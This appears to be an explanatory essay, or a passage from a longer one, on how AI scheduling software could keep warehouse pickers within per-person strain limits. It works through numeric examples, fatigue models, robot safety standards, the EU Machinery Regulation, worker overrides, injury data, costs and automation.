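This can fail badly, although it looks more flexible. Suppose 100 pickers each make 500,000 picks a year and together develop 5 musculoskeletal disorders a year, each costing the company $50,000. The injury cost is $250,000 for 50 million picks, or half a cent per pick. If labour costs $28 an hour and a picker makes 280 picks an hour, each pick is worth about 10 cents. Subtracting the injury cost still leaves about 9.5 cents per pick, so the best schedule still has everyone picking at full speed.

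Raising the price has no effect until it passes 10 cents, when the best schedule contains no picking. At exactly 10 cents, every number of picks is equally good. If risk rises more and more steeply as people tire, some price in between will produce a moderate pace, but the company has to find it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar case about training neural networks. They argue that non-negotiable requirements should be set as limits, because for some problems no fixed penalty for violating them gives the right answer. Even where such a penalty exists, finding it takes trial and error. In their example, the search took seven training runs to reach a target that a method with an explicit limit can reach in one. In a warehouse, each trial would last months, and some of the wrong settings would injure workers.

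Ramirez and colleagues also argue that fixed limits make companies more accountable. Anyone can check whether a worker exceeded 1,940 picks, and a company that raises the limit to 2,200 has visibly relaxed it. Lowering the price c by a tenth also weakens protection, but it looks like routine tuning. They accept that prices suit softer preferences, and that a system that meets a limit in training can still break it on new data. A staffing plan can likewise respect everyone's limit at 6 a.m. and break several after a late truck arrives, so the software has to check the limits throughout the shift.

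A limit can also become a target. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) found that a model trained to satisfy limits on image quality did not raise quality much above the required threshold. That is efficient for images, but a scheduler that behaved the same way would bring every worker close to the limit every day, so the level of the limit matters as much as having one.

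Computing such a schedule is hard, but probably not the main obstacle. *An iterative Constraint Programming approach to integrate maximum workload constraints* (2026) describes a scheduler that caps how much each operator works over a set period. It adds the caps only as they are needed, which keeps the problem smaller. *Scheduling with Mandatory Breaks* (2026) shows that its version of the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case quickly) but can be approximated well.

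### Five pickers with a safe average

The limit has to apply to each person. Suppose five pickers make 1,600, 1,700, 1,750, 1,800 and 2,650 picks in a shift. Their average of 1,900 is under a limit of 1,940, but one picker is 37% over it.

An average limit can also concentrate picks on the fastest picker. That person needs the least paid time for each pick, and each pick counts the same towards the average whoever makes it. A scheduler that maximises output will therefore give that person as many picks as possible and use the slower pickers elsewhere.

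Researchers don't always distinguish between a team's fatigue and an individual's. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a scheduling method that could minimise either one. Minimising the team's total can leave one person exhausted if everyone else has an easy day. Averaging over time causes a similar problem, since a worker who makes 2,900 picks on Monday and 980 on Tuesday has the same daily average as one who makes 1,940 on both days.

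### A picker close to the limit

In Project Elderwand, Amazon's ergonomists proposed a limit of 1,940 picks. At 270 picks an hour, a picker with nine working hours would make 1,620 in the first six and have 320 left for the last three. Continuing at the same pace would add 810.

Suppose that a nearby packer closes 80 boxes an hour, and that each box strains the back as much as one pick. The scheduler has these options:

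| Option for the last three hours | Picks | Boxes | Strain at end of shift | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 810 | 0 | 2,430 | None |
| Slow the flow to 107 picks an hour | 320 | 0 | 1,940 | 490 picks |
| Pick for 71 minutes, rest for 109 | 320 | 0 | 1,940 | 490 picks |
| Pick for 25 minutes, then swap with the packer | 114 | 206 | 1,940 | A few minutes for the swap |

Rotation is the best option here because both stations stay staffed. The packer takes over the picking, makes about 696 picks and ends the shift at about 1,210 units of strain, well under the limit. But this depends on how much the other job strains the back. If each box strained it three times as much as a pick, three hours of packing would add 720 units, and the swap would exceed the limit.

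It also depends on a colleague being able to take on more strain. Late on a peak day, everyone nearby may be close to the limit, and the scheduler then has to choose between slowing the flow of work and giving the picker a break. Both lose the same number of picks, so the company has no reason to prefer one. The picker could choose instead, and might well prefer whichever is easier on a sore back.

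A scheduler that planned ahead from the start could avoid such a sharp change. It could send 216 picks an hour all day, or give workers about 12 minutes of rest each hour. Either way, the rate expected of workers has to fall too, as with a pod gap.

### Measuring fatigue or assuming it

An AI could use better models than a count of picks, which treats the 1,900th pick as no harder than the first and ignores recovery. *A new muscle fatigue and recovery model and its ergonomics application* (2010) calculates how much strength each joint loses during a job and how long it needs to recover, which could help set the length of breaks. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026) examines how strain changes over repeated periods of work and rest, so that schedulers would not have to assume that a worker's state stays constant.

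In *How to Maximize Efficiency in Systems with Exhausted Workers* (2025), workers move between exhausted, moderately efficient and most efficient states, and the scheduler divides tasks among them to maximise efficiency. A warehouse that scheduled work with only this goal would let people rest only when rest raised output, which may not be often enough to prevent shoulder injuries.

Some systems already respond to fatigue as it develops. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes one that estimates a person's energy use from motion tracking. When fatigue passes a safe limit, the system gives tasks to a robot until the person recovers. This approach needs a robot that can do the same job, and many pick stations don't have one.

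Other systems change the person's posture instead of the pace. *A vision-based closed-loop framework for adaptive ergonomic human-robot collaboration* tested a robot that moved its working position according to the operator's posture. Scores on a standard measure of posture risk were significantly lower than at a fixed station, and the benefit was larger when people had to reach far. Menanno's team, whose work Pereira and colleagues cite, used recorded video to find risky tasks and then gave them to a robot. This reduced ergonomic stress by 13%, but the team tracked only one worker, and its fixed redesign could not adapt to how the worker felt on a given day.

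Wearable sensors have had the most realistic trial. Mohapatra and colleagues predicted physical fatigue in 43 manufacturing workers from heart signals, skin temperature and movement. But Pereira and colleagues reported that models trained on one demographic group did much worse on others. A model trained mostly on data from young men could miss an older woman's exhaustion and keep sending her work at a steady pace. A simple count of picks is a cruder measure, but its errors are easier to see.

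### Do robot safety standards cover pace?

Robot safety standards deal mainly with physical contact. ISO 10218-2, the international standard for installing industrial robots, includes limits on how hard a robot may press or strike someone working beside it. The 2025 revision took these limits unchanged from an earlier specification, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026).

None of the headings in the safety requirements chapter of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) mentions work pace. The European edition, CEN's *Robotics* (2025), links the ergonomics requirement in EU machinery law to clauses on layout, protective equipment, manual stations and guiding a robot by hand. The ISO standard is also a poor fit for robots that carry pods, because it excludes hazards from the mobility of robots on mobile platforms or driverless trucks.

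General machinery guidance does cover pace. ISO (2016) advises designers to avoid tying a person's working rhythm to an automatic succession of cycles. The robot standard refers designers to the general risk-assessment method behind that advice, so a careful designer could still consider pace. Under a European standard on work tasks, summarised in iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, tasks should also offer variety and appropriate autonomy, and give people neither too little nor too much to do.

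EU law is more explicit. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to reduce fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking account of principles that include "avoiding a machine-determined work rate" and allowing for differences in people's strength and stamina. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery* from FEES, a federation of ergonomics societies.

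This is weaker than a ban, because designers only have to take the principle into account. The regulation also mainly covers how manufacturers build machines, but the warehouse sets the expected rate. A manufacturer could supply a station that waits for each scan, and the employer could still discipline workers who took too long.

Another of the regulation's rules would suit pacing software. The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of a machine's safety functions, and the machine may not change those limits while it learns if the change could be dangerous. The exposure limit L could be treated the same way, so that the software could learn better ways to assign tasks but only people responsible for safety could change L.

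### Letting workers start, pause and refuse

A worker could trigger each task by scanning or pressing a button, with one or two pods already waiting. This should make the work feel less demanding, as it did in van Dijk's experiment when people led the robot. An AI can also adapt to a person's order of work without setting it. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a pick-and-pack test in which the person chose each task on the spot and the robot arm planned around that choice.

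Targets have to leave room for pauses. One method is to divide the number of items by the time worked, excluding pauses. Someone who handles 240 items in an hour that includes a six-minute pause has a rate of 267 items an hour. But workers could log a pause whenever an awkward item arrived, and managers would soon question pauses again.

A fixed allowance is simpler. Giving workers 45 minutes of free pauses in a nine-hour day would lower a target of 300 items an hour to 275, and nobody would have to explain a trip to the toilet. The allowance should be in addition to the rest that the exposure limit requires, or people would use it to recover from the work.

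A worker or manager should be able to override the AI to reduce someone's load at once and give the reason later. Nobody should be able to override it to push a worker past their limit, even with the worker's consent, because a worker who fears a bad review may not feel free to refuse. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires a machine's stop control to take priority over its start controls.

The company should still log every override, because people notice mistakes in the model. When experts reviewed the schedules in *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025), they found that the software had assigned machine operators to production lines while specialists were changing the tooling, when the operators had no work to do there. Someone who expected punishment for rejecting such an assignment might follow it without reporting the mistake.

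### What the AI learns from injury records

An AI trained only to prevent severe injuries could miss the sprains and strains that were more common at Amazon's robotic sites. It needs data on both kinds of injury, detailed enough to show which job caused each one.

Even complete injury logs can mislead the software. If people at one station rarely report sore wrists because their manager discourages it, the software will treat the station as safe and may send more people there. Anonymous surveys would help correct this because they can reveal unreported pain, as in the poultry study.

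The people who set the limits and analyse the injuries should not report to anyone responsible for output. Soteria's change of aim, from fewer injuries to more picks, shows the risk. Independence would let a safety team keep studying how to reduce injuries even after finding that the answer was expensive. It would not guarantee better analysis, and outsiders may know less about the work.

### Lost output

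Slower work costs money, though perhaps less per item than readers might expect. Keeping to Elderwand's limit would have required about 24% more hours of picking. At 10 cents of labour per pick, that adds about 2.4 cents an item, or $24 million for every billion items. The company might also need more stations, and customers might wait longer on peak days.

Pushing workers harder may add less output than it appears to. Pereira and colleagues cite a simulation by Thürer and others in which a workshop became less efficient when its schedule ignored the slump after a burst of intense work. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who call the gains from such schedules "phantom profits" because errors and absences use them up. But a company can't assume that safety will pay for itself.

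Too much caution is also bad for workers. *PRO-MIND* (2024) warns that overly conservative robots can frustrate people and limit productivity. A limit so low that pickers spend half the day waiting would probably be unpopular, especially if the company responded by cutting their hours.

### Body monitoring and slower workers

A warehouse can apply an exposure limit without body sensors by combining its existing records of every scan with estimates of the strain from each type of pick. Sensors could protect someone who tires unusually early, but the employer would also learn who that person is. Pereira and colleagues warn that monitoring without transparency can make workers distrust the employer over privacy and job security. Keeping the readings on the device and sending the scheduler only a request for a break could reduce this risk, though a manager could still count the requests.

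Personal limits raise a similar problem. A picker with a weak shoulder might be safe at 1,400 picks and a colleague at 2,200, so no single limit suits both. But if the company knows both numbers, it has a reason to employ only the second picker. Scheduling by group is no fairer. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a rotation plan that took account of age, weight and gender, but an employer that assigned jobs this way could break discrimination law.

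Setting one limit that is safe for most people, with lower limits for workers who ask, avoids much of this. Workers with lower limits need the same pay and hours as everyone else, and the company should leave them out of speed rankings. The fastest pickers may still object, since at 300 picks an hour they would reach the limit of 1,940 picks after about six and a half hours and have to move to other work.

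### Replacing the pickers altogether

Full automation would remove the strain but also the jobs, and it is harder to achieve than it looks. Greenawalt announced in October 2025 that Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms, could handle about 75% of the types of item Amazon stores at its sites. By late February 2026, Amazon no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, though it says it will keep using the underlying technology.

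Partial automation can make the remaining work harder. Suppose 75 of every 100 items are easy and add 1 unit of strain each, while the other 25 are awkward and add 3 each, for an average of 1.5. If robots take all the easy items, the average for people rises to 3, so they have to work at half the rate just to keep their hourly strain the same. A company that automates in stages would therefore need to lower its workers' targets as its robots improve.

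People who move from picking to supervising robots face a different strain. *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction* describes a study by Cymek and colleagues in which people who searched for defects alone found more on average than those who worked with a robot partner. People seem to have paid less attention when a robot was also checking. The Machinery Regulation directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, so supervisors may need a limit on their hours of monitoring, just as pickers need a limit on picks.
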